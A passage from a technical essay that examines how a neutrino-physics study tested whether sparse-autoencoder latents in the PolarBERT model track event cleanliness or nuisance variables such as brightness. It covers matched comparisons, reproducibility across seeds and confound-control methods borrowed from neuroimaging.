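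A classifier trained on the latent and the charge together measures how well the two jointly predict the class, not how well the latent does at fixed charge. Janes, Longton and Pepe, in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*, distinguish adjusting for a covariate from measuring how much a marker improves on it. A combined score can be high mainly because the covariate predicts the class well. In another example from Janes and Pepe, the covariate is 1.5 standard deviations higher among the positive cases, the marker is only 0.5 higher, and their correlation is 0.1. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of about 0.86, but the marker's adjusted AUROC is only about 0.60. The fair test of what a latent adds would be the improvement over charge alone, but even that doesn't measure how well the latent separates events of equal charge.

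### The rules in the neutrino study

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set the rule for each verdict before the corresponding evaluation on held-out events, and they report both failed and successful replications.

The first requirement for a primary candidate is a discovery AUROC of at least 0.75. In the invented example, C and D would meet it, while A and B, which have identical scores, would fall just short.

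Next comes the matched comparison. The researchers match positive and negative events jointly on five variables and recompute the AUROC:

- Total charge is the measure of brightness.
- Pulse count is closely related to the length of the model's input.
- Non-auxiliary pulse count measures how many fully digitized pulses the event contains.
- True zenith and true azimuth give the neutrino's direction, which PolarBERT was trained to reconstruct and which many latents follow to some extent.

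Joint matching is stricter than matching on one variable at a time. Two events with the same charge can have very different numbers of pulses, so a latent that tracks pulse count could pass a test that controlled only for charge. But an event's two pulse counts together determine $f_{aux}$, which helps define the classes, so clean and auxiliary-dominated events cannot match exactly on both counts.

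The study uses several matching schemes, and a primary candidate has to survive every scheme that yields usable pairs. The researchers describe survival as still clearing the validation threshold, but their table of fixed rules gives an AUROC figure only for discovery, which makes borderline cases harder to judge. They report the lowest score across the schemes, which is sensible because an average could hide one nuisance variable that explains the latent's behaviour. If they compute that score on all the matched events together, it may be somewhat too low for latents that respond to the matched variables, and a pass would then be more convincing than a failure.

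A latent that passes the matched comparison but scores below 0.75 in discovery can still qualify as a secondary result. This exception helps with latents like E, whose raw score is low only because brightness reduces it. However, a latent with a low enough raw score may rank too low to reach the matched comparison.

The researchers also compare each candidate with other latents that fire about equally often, to avoid mistaking the effects of a high firing rate for a connection to the concept. The comparison pool excludes latents that fire on more than 30 percent of events or are in the top tenth for average activation when active, because such latents contribute broadly to reconstruction. For the brightness analysis within the clean class, the researchers also exclude 43 latents that track charge, because otherwise some comparison latents would carry the property under study.

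The researchers then confirm the chosen latent on fresh events, leaving every choice and threshold unchanged. The last check, the within-class brightness contrast, compares the bright and dim subsets of the clean class. The gap in charge between the two subsets makes them easier to separate, so the AUROC probably overstates how well a latent would order clean events by brightness in general. The researchers run a similar contrast within the auxiliary-dominated class. In the invented example, the within-auxiliary score distinguishes C, which needs both properties, from D, which responds to brightness in either class.

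Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues write that the within-clean test "eliminates most of the weaker candidates", which is easy to misread. A latent that does not separate bright-clean from dim-clean events has failed only as a detector of brightness within the clean class. If it also passed the matched comparison, it would be a better candidate for a pure cleanliness label than a latent that did separate them. By the same reasoning, the researchers call latent 640 "bright-clean" because it passes the matched comparison but also depends on brightness within the clean class.

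Most of this procedure would also work on real detector data, since charge and pulse counts come from the readout. The true direction is known only in simulation, so researchers working with real events would have to match on a reconstructed direction or leave direction out. A reconstructed direction is probably a weaker control here, because it is likely to be least accurate for the dim and noisy events that make up one side of the comparison.

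## Latents that keep their label

In the reference dictionary, latent 640 is the only primary candidate for a latent that keeps its label, and latent 1006 is a secondary result. Two more latents, from dictionaries for earlier layers of PolarBERT, track an event's depth in the detector, and matching barely changes their scores.

### Latent 640

A latent that fires on a fraction $p$ of clean events can have an AUROC of at most $(1+p)/2$. Latent 640 has an AUROC of 0.911 on the confirmation events, so it must fire on at least 82 percent of the clean ones.

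Latent 640 also fires on many events that are not clean. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report that clean events are 15.4 times as common among the top 1 percent of its activations as in the discovery set overall. Clean events can make up at most 100 percent of that top 1 percent, so they make up at most 6.5 percent of the whole set. The latent fires on 13.9 percent of events, so more than half of the events that activate it are not clean. Most of these are probably intermediate events, which belong to neither class and so do not affect the AUROC. The latent's strongest activations are a much better guide to clean events than whether it is active at all.

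Matching lowers the score, but the latent still separates the classes clearly. Under the strictest scheme, the AUROC is 0.787 on the confirmation events and 0.818 in discovery, so charge, pulse counts and direction cannot explain the whole raw score. PC10, the principal component that also separates these classes, falls from 0.846 to 0.727. The latent's AUROC exceeds PC10's by about the same amount before and after matching.

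Within the clean class, latent 640 separates bright events from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.821. A pure event-quality latent should score about 0.5, so the researchers call this one "bright-clean" instead. In the set reserved for interventions, the event that activates it most strongly fits the name, with 391 photoelectrons in just 12 sensors on three strings.

The 0.821 score may overstate the role of brightness a little, because clean events still differ in how many auxiliary pulses they contain. By the earlier estimate, an event becomes clean once the model's input contains about 121 non-auxiliary pulses, and no auxiliary pulses remain at 127. Dim-clean events therefore probably contain a few auxiliary pulses and bright-clean events almost none. A latent sensitive to that small difference would score above 0.5 even if it did not respond to brightness. Matching bright-clean and dim-clean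 events on $f_{aux}$ would show how much the difference raises the score.

Latent 640 resembles latent C from the invented example, which responds only to events that are both bright and clean. But these results would also fit latent D, which responds to each property separately. The brightness contrast within the auxiliary-dominated class could distinguish the two.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ran that test and found no latent that passed. That fits C, which scores 0.50 on the test, but D scores only 0.70 and would also fail if the threshold were 0.75. The result therefore doesn't settle whether latent 640 needs both properties or merely responds to each. The name "bright-clean" is reasonable in either case, as long as nobody reads it as proof that the latent needs both.

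### Which events the 0.911 compares

The study describes the positive class in two ways. Its tables give a score of 0.911 for clean events, while its text describes separating bright-clean events from "strongly auxiliary, dim events". If the text were literally correct, the two groups would differ in brightness by construction.

If the only events were bright clean ones and dim auxiliary-dominated ones, the score of the invented latent A, which responds only to brightness, would rise from 0.74 to 0.90, close to latent 640's raw score. Latent C's score would also rise to 0.90, from 0.82, so the two would be indistinguishable on this measure.

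The tables are probably right. The study's definition of the contrast class has no charge limit, and if one class were entirely bright and the other entirely dim, there would be almost no pairs to match on charge. The text probably describes typical members of the two classes. Whichever description is correct, the matched score of 0.787 is better evidence for the "clean" half of the label than 0.911.

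### Latent 1006

Latent 1006 fires on 8.7 percent of events and has a discovery AUROC of 0.698, below the 0.75 required of a primary candidate. Its enrichment is 14.9, close to latent 640's, so its strongest activations indicate a clean event almost as reliably. But it probably misses many clean events. A latent that fired on 40 percent of clean events and on no auxiliary-dominated ones would have an AUROC of 0.70.

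The researchers kept this latent as a secondary result because it passed the matched controls. On the confirmation events, its raw AUROC is 0.694 and its lowest matched AUROC is 0.84. Brightness can cause such an increase by lowering the raw score, as it does for the invented latent E, but so can a change in the mix of events.

The exact size of the increase deserves little weight, because on the discovery events the same latent had an almost identical raw score but a lowest matched score of only 0.699. The difference may be because the strictest matching scheme left few pairs, or because different schemes produced usable pairs in the two sets. Both matched scores are well above 0.5, which is some evidence that latent 1006 contains information about cleanliness beyond the matched variables, but how much is unclear.

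### Depth in the early layers

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the CLS token after earlier transformer blocks. They looked for latents that distinguish events by their depth in the detector, with these results:

| Layer | Latent | Raw AUROC | Lowest matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 171 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 191 | 0.925 | 0.899 |
| 8 | none passed | 0.598 (best) | – |

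At layer 2, matching changes the scores very little. The earlier formula for on/off latents gives similar raw and adjusted scores when the classes hardly differ in the nuisance variable. Depth classes probably differ little in brightness, because an event at any depth can be bright or dim.

This makes "depth" a much easier label to defend than "clean". The score at layer 2 barely changes after matching, so charge, pulse counts and direction do not explain the separation there. The latent still might not stay selective if depth were strongly correlated with one of them. Matching has a slightly larger effect at layer 3, where it raises the share of pairs in the wrong order from 7.5 to about 10 percent.

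At layer 8, where latents 640 and 1006 come from, the best raw score for depth is 0.598, and no latent passed. Depth may still be present in the model. Sensor positions enter PolarBERT with the individual pulses, and later blocks can use the pulse vectors as well as the CLS token. Information can also be spread over many latents even if none of them tracks it well. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single layer's dictionary as an inventory of what the network represents.

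### Counterparts in other dictionaries

The researchers trained three more dictionaries with different random seeds and repeated the search and tests to check whether the clean-side latents were an accident of one training run. Each cell below gives the latent's number, followed by its raw AUROC and its lowest matched AUROC on the confirmation events.

| Role | Seed 1 (reference) | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
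|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary clean latent | 640: 0.911, 0.787 | 754: 0.874, 0.740 | 617: 0.912, 0.781 | 947: 0.996, 0.987 |
| Secondary clean latent | 1006: 0.694, 0.84 | 662: 0.744, 0.697 | 918: 0.691, 0.836 | 808: 0.679, 0.831 |
| Both pass all controls | yes | no | yes | yes |

The counterpart of latent 640 passes in three of four seeds, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. All the latents that passed have matched scores of at least 0.78, and the two that failed have 0.740 and 0.697, so the threshold was probably 0.75. If so, latent 754 missed it by only 0.01, which could be sampling error. Latent 1006 would have failed the same threshold on the discovery events, so the case for keeping it depends mostly on the confirmation events.

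The most surprising result is from seed 4, where latent 947 separates the classes almost perfectly and loses almost nothing after matching, even though PolarBERT and the training settings were the same. A single latent can therefore separate these classes better than latent 640 does with its score of 0.911. "Bright-clean" may not be the right name for latent 947, though. The seed-by-seed results include raw and matched scores but no within-clean comparison, so they support "clean" much better than "bright".

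The researchers also varied the dictionary size (2, 4 and 8 times the length of the activation vector) and the average number of active latents (8, 16 and 32). Every dictionary they tested contained a counterpart of latent 640 that passed the controls, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.99. This is reassuring because the toy experiments showed that a poor choice of sparsity can mix correlated features. However, changing only the seed moved the score nearly as much, from 0.874 to 0.996, and produced one failure, so running several seeds for each setting would be a stronger test.

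A latent that reappears in every seed is not a fluke of one training run, but it could still track a nuisance variable. Latent 973, for example, has a counterpart in every seed but fails the selectivity tests. Testing a latent on fresh events has the same limitation.

### Why the role recurs but the number does not

The number assigned to a latent is arbitrary because the decoder sums the contributions of all the latents, and their order doesn't affect the sum. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the latents changes the weight matrices but not the function they compute. Two runs could therefore learn identical latents and number them differently.

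In practice the latents also differ between autoencoders, because the training objective has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two autoencoders trained on the language model Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other autoencoder, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Only 42 percent were shared, and the figure was 30 percent for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

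Smaller dictionaries shared more of their latents, which is encouraging for a dictionary of 1,024. But TopK autoencoders, which include BatchTopK, shared fewer than older types with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when more latents were active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that about 64 percent of latents were stable across seeds with a sparsity setting of 64, 56 percent with 128 and almost none with 256.

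In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents occupied similar regions of the activation space across runs, but each run divided those regions into different directions. The stable latents fired more often on average and accounted for most of the reconstruction.

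The two clean-side latents in the neutrino study may divide a shared region in this way. In seed 2, the primary latent is weaker than in the other seeds and the secondary one has a higher raw score, which suggests a more even division. Consistent with this, removing both latents in seed 2 had nearly twice the effect of removing only the primary one on a network that predicts reconstruction error, while in the other three seeds removing both added almost nothing. The broader pattern is stable across seeds, each of which has more than 100 latents whose average activation falls as the auxiliary fraction rises.

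*PhysSAE* (2026), a second physics example, shows a similar contrast between individual latents and larger structure. It applies sparse autoencoders to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. Its measure of causal localisation was stable across training runs of the physics network, but individual latents were not stable across autoencoder seeds. The parallel is loose because the two comparisons vary different seeds.

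Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched latents across dictionaries by role, so latents 640, 754, 617 and 947 may not point in similar directions. Comparing their decoder directions would be straightforward, since all four dictionaries are public and describe the same 256-number vector. High similarity would suggest that training keeps finding the same feature, while low similarity would suggest that several different directions can serve as a "clean" latent. If similarity is low, the label would describe a role within the representation rather than a unique component of it.

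## What can make the verdict wrong

A latent can pass the matched comparison while tracking a nuisance variable, or fail it while tracking the concept. Most causes of these errors lie in how researchers define the classes and which events they can match, so more events of the same kind would not remove them.

### Too few events to match

Latent 195, the auxiliary-side latent, passed its matched controls with a lowest AUROC of 0.854 on the confirmation events. But this score covers only some of the planned tests, because every scheme that also matched on non-auxiliary pulse count produced no usable pairs. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues explain that the class almost determines that count.

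By definition, more than 90 percent of the pulses in an auxiliary-dominated event are auxiliary. The model's input holds at most 127 pulses, so such an event has at most 12 non-auxiliary ones. A clean event could have that few only if it contained no auxiliary pulses. If every readout adds about 29 noise pulses, as estimated earlier, clean events with so few pulses should be very rare, and most clean events should have at least 121 non-auxiliary pulses.

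The study's rule requires a latent to survive every "evaluable" scheme, so a latent cannot fail a scheme that yields no pairs. A latent that fired only when an event had few non-auxiliary pulses could therefore also pass. "Auxiliary activity" may be the right name for latent 195, but this comparison cannot distinguish it from "few non-auxiliary pulses". A third verdict, "not tested", would be more accurate for each variable without overlap.

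Latent 640 has a similar problem, even though its contrast class has a looser limit of 80 percent auxiliary pulses. More than 95 percent of the pulses in a clean event are non-auxiliary, but fewer than 20 percent are in a contrast event. If the two events have the same number of non-auxiliary pulses, the contrast event must have at least 4.75 times as many pulses in total. If the mismatch is split evenly between the two counts, each still differs by a factor of about 2.2. Any scheme that matched on both counts either found no pairs or accepted poorly matched ones, so the matched score of 0.787 is weaker evidence against the latent tracking pulse counts than it appears.

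Contrast events and bright-clean events probably don't fully overlap in charge either. Auxiliary pulses must carry more than 80 percent of the charge in a contrast event. If each auxiliary pulse carries about one photoelectron, the 127 pulses in the input limit a contrast event to just under 160 photoelectrons, where the bright-clean subset begins. Brighter contrast events would need larger auxiliary pulses, or extra charge from pulses that did not fit into the input. The matched score for latent 640 may therefore provide little information about the bright-clean events the latent was named after.

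One remedy is to compare less extreme classes. If one event is 40 percent auxiliary pulses, another is 60 percent, and both have the same number of non-auxiliary pulses, their total pulse counts differ by a factor of only 1.5. The latent would probably separate these classes less well, but researchers could match them much more closely.

### Classes that depend on brightness

Suppose a very bright event has 130 non-auxiliary pulses and 300 auxiliary ones. About 70 percent of the recorded pulses are auxiliary, but the preprocessing selects non-auxiliary pulses first, so the model receives 127 non-auxiliary pulses and no auxiliary ones. This makes $f_{aux}$ zero, so the event counts as clean.

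Any event with at least 121 non-auxiliary pulses meets the pulse-count condition for "clean", however much noise the detector recorded, because at most six places are left for auxiliary pulses. It must also meet the charge condition, but six pulses will rarely carry 5 percent of the charge in such an event. A bright enough event will therefore almost always count as clean, though this is an inference from the definitions and not a result the study reports.

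Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues have good reason to define the classes on the model's input, because a latent cannot respond directly to pulses that the preprocessing discarded. For the 87 percent of events that fit whole, the fractions are the same as for the full event, and for the rest they describe what the model received.

The 87 percent figure is less reassuring for the clean class. Clean events make up at most 6.5 percent of the discovery set, while 13 percent of all events do not fit whole, so every clean event could be truncated. The noise estimate suggests that most are. A latent that passes may then indicate only that non-auxiliary pulses filled the input, not that the detector recorded little noise.

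Researchers could check this by recomputing the auxiliary fraction on all the recorded pulses and counting how many clean events stay clean. This would test whether the label "clean" suits the events. They could also repeat the test on events whose pulses all fit in the model's input, if enough of these are clean. That would be a fairer test of the latent because the model received every pulse.

### Differences that remain after grouping

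Events in the same class can still differ in auxiliary fraction, the property that defines the class. An event is "clean" if its auxiliary fraction is below 0.05, which is a stricter condition for short events than for long ones. An event with 20 or fewer pulses can meet it only if it contains no auxiliary pulses, because one pulse in 20 is already 5 percent. An event with 21 pulses can contain one, and an event with 127 can contain six.

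The bright-clean and dim-clean subsets may therefore differ in auxiliary pulses as well as in brightness, as noted for latent 640. Among very short events, the dim ones would be the purest, but among events that fill the input, the dim ones probably contain more auxiliary pulses. Matching the two subsets on the number of auxiliary pulses as well as on $f_{aux}$ would remove most of this ambiguity.

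Wide brightness bands cause the same problem in the matched comparison. Suppose the number of clean events rises linearly with charge, from zero at the bottom of the range to a maximum at the top, while the number of auxiliary-dominated events falls linearly from a maximum to zero. A latent whose activation equals the charge has a raw AUROC of 0.83, but a perfect match on charge would give 0.5 because the latent contains no other information. Dividing the range into equal bands and averaging the AUROC within them, weighted by the number of clean events in each band, gives the following results.

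| Number of charge bands | Matched AUROC of a pure brightness latent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.57 |

Even with ten bands, some brightness difference remains, because clean events tend to lie towards the top of each band and auxiliary-dominated events towards the bottom. A matched score of 0.6 therefore means little unless we know how closely the events were matched in brightness. A threshold of 0.75 gives some protection against the remaining difference, but not when the matching is very coarse.

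An easy check is to run charge itself through the same matched comparison, as if it were a latent. Any departure from 0.5 reflects brightness differences that the matching failed to remove. Researchers in brain imaging use a similar check. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared three methods of correcting for sex and recruitment site, and tested whether, after each correction, the brain data still predicted these confounds and the confounds still predicted alcohol misuse.

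The gap between the dim-clean and bright-clean subsets, from 122.16 to 160 photoelectrons, raises the within-clean score. Suppose clean events are spread evenly between 80 and 200 photoelectrons, and a latent's activation is the charge plus random noise with a standard deviation of 40. The AUROC is about 0.91 with the gap, but 0.83 if we split the events at 140 and leave none out. If we draw two clean events at random, the brighter one has the higher activation only 73 percent of the time.

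The latent is the same in all three cases, so a rank correlation over all the clean events would be a useful addition to latent 640's score of 0.821.

### Matching on part of the concept

Matching on more variables is not always safer, because some of them may be part of the concept or a consequence of it.

The choice of matching variable alone can change the result from perfect separation to chance. Among events with 60 pulses in total, a clean event has at least 58 non-auxiliary pulses and an auxiliary-dominated event has at most five. A latent that counts non-auxiliary pulses separates the two perfectly, so its AUROC after matching on total pulse count is 1. If there were pairs with equal non-auxiliary counts, the same latent would score 0.5 on them.

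Neither score is wrong, because they measure different things. At a fixed total, the non-auxiliary count determines the auxiliary fraction $f_{aux}$, so the latent does track $f_{aux}$ in that comparison. Matching on the non-auxiliary count instead tests whether the latent also responds to the number of auxiliary pulses. Researchers have to decide which test a latent must pass to count as "clean" before they can interpret a failure.

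Whether to match events on total charge depends on the label being tested. Light from the particle raises the total charge and usually lowers the auxiliary fraction, so matching on charge removes much of the normal difference between good and bad events. A latent that recognizes good events by their light would then fail the test. For the label "clean", that verdict is probably right, because the latent would also fire on bright events that were not clean. For a broader label such as "well-recorded event", brightness might be part of the meaning, in which case the test would be too strict.

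Matching on the error in PolarBERT's predicted direction would be a clearer mistake. Event quality presumably affects that error, so matching on it would pair noisy events that have unusually small errors with clean events that have unusually large ones. The study does not match on this error. Two of its five matching variables, the true zenith and azimuth, describe the neutrino before it produces any light, so event quality cannot affect them. For the other three, it would help to report the score with and without matching on each one.

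### A different set of events after matching

Matching raises the AUROC of latent 1006 from 0.694 to 0.837 on the confirmation events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues do not explain the increase, but it could come from a change in which events are counted.

If latent 1006 is either on or off and never fires on auxiliary-dominated events, an AUROC of 0.694 means that it fires on 39 percent of all clean events, and 0.837 means that it fires on 67 percent of matched clean events. If only a fifth of clean events were matched, it would fire on about 32 percent of the rest. Clean events that resemble auxiliary-dominated ones are likely to be dimmer, so the latent may detect relatively dim clean events. Comparing its firing rates on matched and unmatched clean events would test this.

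The rule about evaluable schemes could add to the effect, because losing a scheme can only raise the lowest score or leave it unchanged. The lowest score in the discovery set was 0.699. The confirmation set is about 14 percent smaller, so a scheme that barely found enough pairs in the discovery set could have dropped out in the confirmation set. Listing each scheme's score and number of pairs would show whether this happened.

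Brain imaging researchers face this problem when they train a classifier to predict something about a person from a scan and need to know which information it used. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) studies the problem in detail by predicting the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

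Their first method was to discard people until brain size and gender no longer had a significant correlation, which removed 40 to 46 percent of the sample. They expected the classifier to do worse without help from brain size, but it often did as well as before or better. (With 117 people left, a correlation of up to about 0.15 would still count as non-significant by their criterion, so some confounding could remain too.)

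To find out why discarding samples to balance a confound can raise accuracy, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with a single feature and examined the one in which discarding helped the most, a deliberately extreme case. Accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier had been wrong on 75 percent of the discarded samples but only 20 percent of the rest. In the real scans, too, the discarded people were harder to classify. The researchers conclude that this way of balancing a confound makes performance look better than it is.

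The simulation used one feature, so the mechanism also applies to a single latent. The invented latent E, which fires more often on clean events and less often on bright ones, is an example. Matching each auxiliary-dominated or clean event at most once keeps 400 events from each class and discards 600. If we call an event clean whenever E fires, we classify 70 percent of the kept events correctly and 50 percent of the discarded ones.

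Whether this is a bias depends on the question. It is a bias for a classifier meant for everyone, because the discarded people belong to the population. For a latent, the matched comparison is meant to show how well it separates events of equal brightness, and 0.70 is the correct answer for E. It would be wrong to present 0.70 as E's accuracy on all events. Likewise, 0.837 should not replace 0.694 in a description of how well latent 1006 detects clean events.

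### Regressing the nuisance variable out

The second method Snoek and colleagues tested keeps every participant. For each feature, it fits a straight line that predicts the feature from brain size, then subtracts the prediction. When they did this on the whole data set before training the classifier, performance fell below chance in many analyses. In simulations without real signal, the drop grew with the number of features and with the correlation between the confound and the class. With 1,000 features and a perfect correlation, the classifier was wrong every time.

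A classifier that is always wrong must have learned something, and here it learned the wrong sign. Fitting the regression on the whole sample pushes each feature's correlation with the class unusually close to zero, so if the correlation is slightly positive in the training data, it tends to be slightly negative in the test data. Fitting the regression on the training data only, and applying it to both, removed the problem. Gender prediction was then about 70 percent accurate, compared with up to about 85 percent without any control.

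The preprint calls this the only method that controls for confounds appropriately. The journal version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), says it "appears to" be the only one among those tested.

The below-chance result hardly applies to a single fixed latent. The matched comparison doesn't involve training a classifier on the latent's activations, so no classifier can learn the wrong sign. The result would matter for a probe that combines many latents after charge has been regressed out of all of them.

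Regressing out charge creates a problem for sparse latents that it does not create for brain scans. Latent 640 is exactly zero on 86 percent of events. If its fitted line rises with charge, subtracting the line gives a zero event with 200 photoelectrons a lower value than a zero event with 50. The correction therefore ranks tied events by charge, adding a dependence on brightness that the latent did not have on those events. In the extreme case, a latent that is zero on both classes goes from an AUROC of 0.5 to nearly 0 if clean events are almost always brighter. Comparing events of similar charge avoids this because it leaves the zeros unchanged.

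### Ties, small samples and repeated tests

Ties at zero pull the AUROC towards 0.5. In the matched comparison, this underrates latents that are precise but rarely fire. In the within-class comparison, it makes latents look less dependent on brightness than they are. For example, a latent that fires on 10 percent of bright-clean events and no dim-clean ones scores only 0.55, so it seems almost independent of brightness even though, among clean events, it fires only on bright ones.

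If a latent rarely fires, a low matched score is not evidence that it tracks brightness. Firing rates are more informative. Researchers can report how often the latent fires on clean and auxiliary-dominated events at each brightness level, and on bright and dim events within a class.

Small matched samples add random error. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues do not report how many pairs each scheme produced. The confirmation set has at most about 3,900 clean events, and strict matching may have kept only a small fraction of them.

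With 50 events on each side, the AUROC estimate for a latent with a true matched AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.045. If five schemes gave independent estimates, the lowest would average about 0.75, so the latent would fail a threshold of 0.75 about half the time. The effect is smaller because the schemes share events, but taking the lowest score still makes good latents more likely to fail when samples are small. Confidence intervals for each scheme and a minimum number of pairs fixed in advance would help.

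False passes are also more likely in very small samples. With ten events on each side and few ties, a latent without any information reaches 0.75 about 3 percent of the time, so among 20 such latents there is nearly an even chance that at least one does. With 50 events on each side, such a latent would almost never reach 0.75.

Confirming results on fresh events limits the effect of searching through 1,024 latents, but this protection weakens as the same confirmation set is reused. The researchers reran their pipeline for four seeds, several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, and other layers. If these runs shared the same confirmation events, an unusual group of events could affect all of them in the same way, and agreement between seeds would not reveal it. This is unlikely to matter for raw scores based on thousands of events, but it could matter for a matched score that depends on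 a few dozen. The public data set has 138 million events and the study used one million, so a new confirmation set for the final candidates would be easy to draw.

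## Other ways to separate a concept from a nuisance variable

The matched and within-class comparisons use only existing events, and they fail where the two classes never have the same brightness. Other methods of dealing with a nuisance variable each make their own assumption.

| Method | Main assumption | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | The nuisance variable has a straight-line effect | Whether a latent is still associated with the concept on average |
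| Reweighting and retraining | Both classes cover the same range of the nuisance variable | Whether a classifier can separate the classes without that variable |
| Editing the input | The model handles edited inputs like natural ones | Whether a particular change is enough to alter a latent's activation |

### Partial correlation

In brain scans, the usual nuisance variable is age. Older people have more brain shrinkage and higher rates of Alzheimer's disease, so a latent that tracks normal aging will also correlate with the diagnosis. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) corrected for age when labelling the latents of BrainIAC, a transformer trained on brain scans. The study used 13,218 scans from 1,974 people who were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's. Only 161 of the 1,536 latents in the ninth layer's dictionary ever fired.

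For a latent $j$, a clinical variable $c$ and age $a$, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{jc\cdot a} = \frac{r_{jc} - r_{ja}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{1-r_{ja}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{ca}^2}}$$

Each $r$ is an ordinary Spearman correlation between two of the variables. The product $r_{ja}\,r_{ca}$ is the correlation we would expect between latent and diagnosis if age were the only link between them. If a latent has a correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.50 with age, and the correlation between age and diagnosis is 0.40, age accounts for 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the 0.30. The partial correlation is then 0.10/(0.866 × 0.917), or about 0.13.

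Nerrise and colleagues labelled each latent by its strongest significant partial correlation with diagnosis, sex, a genetic risk factor or another illness such as diabetes. If no partial correlation was significant but the raw correlation with age was, they labelled the latent "aging". Seven of the 161 latents were labelled Alzheimer's-related, and 122 had no clinical label.

Without the age correction, no latent received the Alzheimer's label. Yet Nerrise and colleagues also state that nearly every latent would appear related to Alzheimer's without it. They don't reconcile these statements, but both can be true if they refer to different criteria. The latent in the example has a raw correlation of 0.30 with diagnosis, which is highly significant in a sample of this size, so it looks disease-related if the criterion is significance. But its correlation with age is 0.50, so it will be labeled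 "aging" if the label goes to the strongest correlation and age is one of the options. Nerrise and colleagues found that every latent correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

The zero therefore results from the labelling rule, and does not show that the correction uncovered a previously invisible disease signal. The corrected rule also removes age from the competing labels, so the example latent could be labelled "Alzheimer's-related" based on a partial correlation of 0.13, even though it tracks age much more closely.

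#### One adjusted number or several

Partial correlation uses all the data and gives a single number, which is convenient when there are hundreds of latents and dozens of variables, but very different latents can get the same number. The table below applies the formula to the five invented latents from the earlier example, with cleanliness as the concept and brightness as the nuisance variable.

| Latent | Fires on | Correlation with cleanliness | Correlation with brightness | Partial correlation with cleanliness |
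|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bright events | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| B | clean events | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| C | events that are both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| D | either, and most often both | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| E | clean events, less often if bright | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 |

The method correctly rejects A, which responds only to brightness. But it barely distinguishes B, C and D, even though B ignores brightness and C does not separate the classes among dim events. Computing matched scores separately for bright and dim events, and brightness contrasts separately within each class, would distinguish the three.

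The straight-line assumption can also make a latent that tracks only the nuisance variable appear to track the concept. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of people in their sixties, seventies and eighties, and the disease affects 10, 10 and 40 percent of them. A latent fires on everyone in their eighties and nobody else. Within each age group it contains no information about the disease, so a matched comparison gives exactly 0.5. Its partial correlation with the disease is still 0.19, because both the latent and the disease rise sharply at the same age and a straight line cannot fit that jump. Using ranks, as Nerrise and colleagues do, removes the effect of many curved relationships but not this one.

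The same assumption lets partial correlation produce an estimate where matching cannot. In the neutrino study, some matching schemes produced no usable pairs for latent 195. A partial correlation would still give a number there, by extending a fitted line into a region where there are no events to check it against. The lack of overlap would therefore be easy to miss.

#### Replication and remaining nuisance variables

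Nerrise and colleagues then applied the same dictionary, without retraining, to 1,266 scans from a separate Australian study. The latents' age-corrected correlations with diagnosis agreed closely between the two groups of patients (r = 0.89). As with the fresh events in the neutrino study, this agreement makes a fluke unlikely but doesn't rule out a correlated variable present in both groups.

Another test in the paper gives some support to the labels. The seven Alzheimer's-related latents together had an AUROC of 0.720 for predicting which patients with mild impairment would later develop the disease. The 13 latents labelled with other illnesses scored 0.507, about chance, while age, sex and the genetic risk factor scored 0.643 without any scan. The prediction used the latents' activations without removing age from them, so age may still account for some of the 0.720.

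Correcting for age does not control for other nuisance variables, such as the scanner's manufacturer. Between 11 and 29 latents in each layer were associated with the manufacturer, concentrated in layers 10 to 12. If one hospital sees more Alzheimer's patients and also uses a particular brand of scanner, a latent associated with the manufacturer can keep a significant partial correlation with diagnosis after the age correction. Partial correlation can control for several variables at once, so adding the manufacturer to the correction would be an easy check.

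Many latents were also associated with the use of Alzheimer's drugs, including 26 of the 161 with memantine. Correcting for drug use would be harder to justify, because patients take these drugs as a result of the diagnosis. The correction would remove part of the concept, as would matching neutrino events on the error in their predicted direction.

### Reweighting events and retraining

Particle physicists often want to know which variables a classifier relies on to separate an interesting signal from background. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) proposed a method called data planing in *What is the Machine Learning?*. It gives every event a weight inversely proportional to how common its value of some variable is within its class:

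$$w_c(q) \propto \frac{1}{p_c(q)}$$

Here $p_c(q)$ is the distribution of the variable $q$ in class $c$. After weighting, $q$ has the same flat distribution in both classes, so it no longer helps tell them apart. The physicists then train a new classifier on the weighted events and compare it with the original. A large drop in performance means $q$ contained much of the useful information, and any remaining performance must come from other information.

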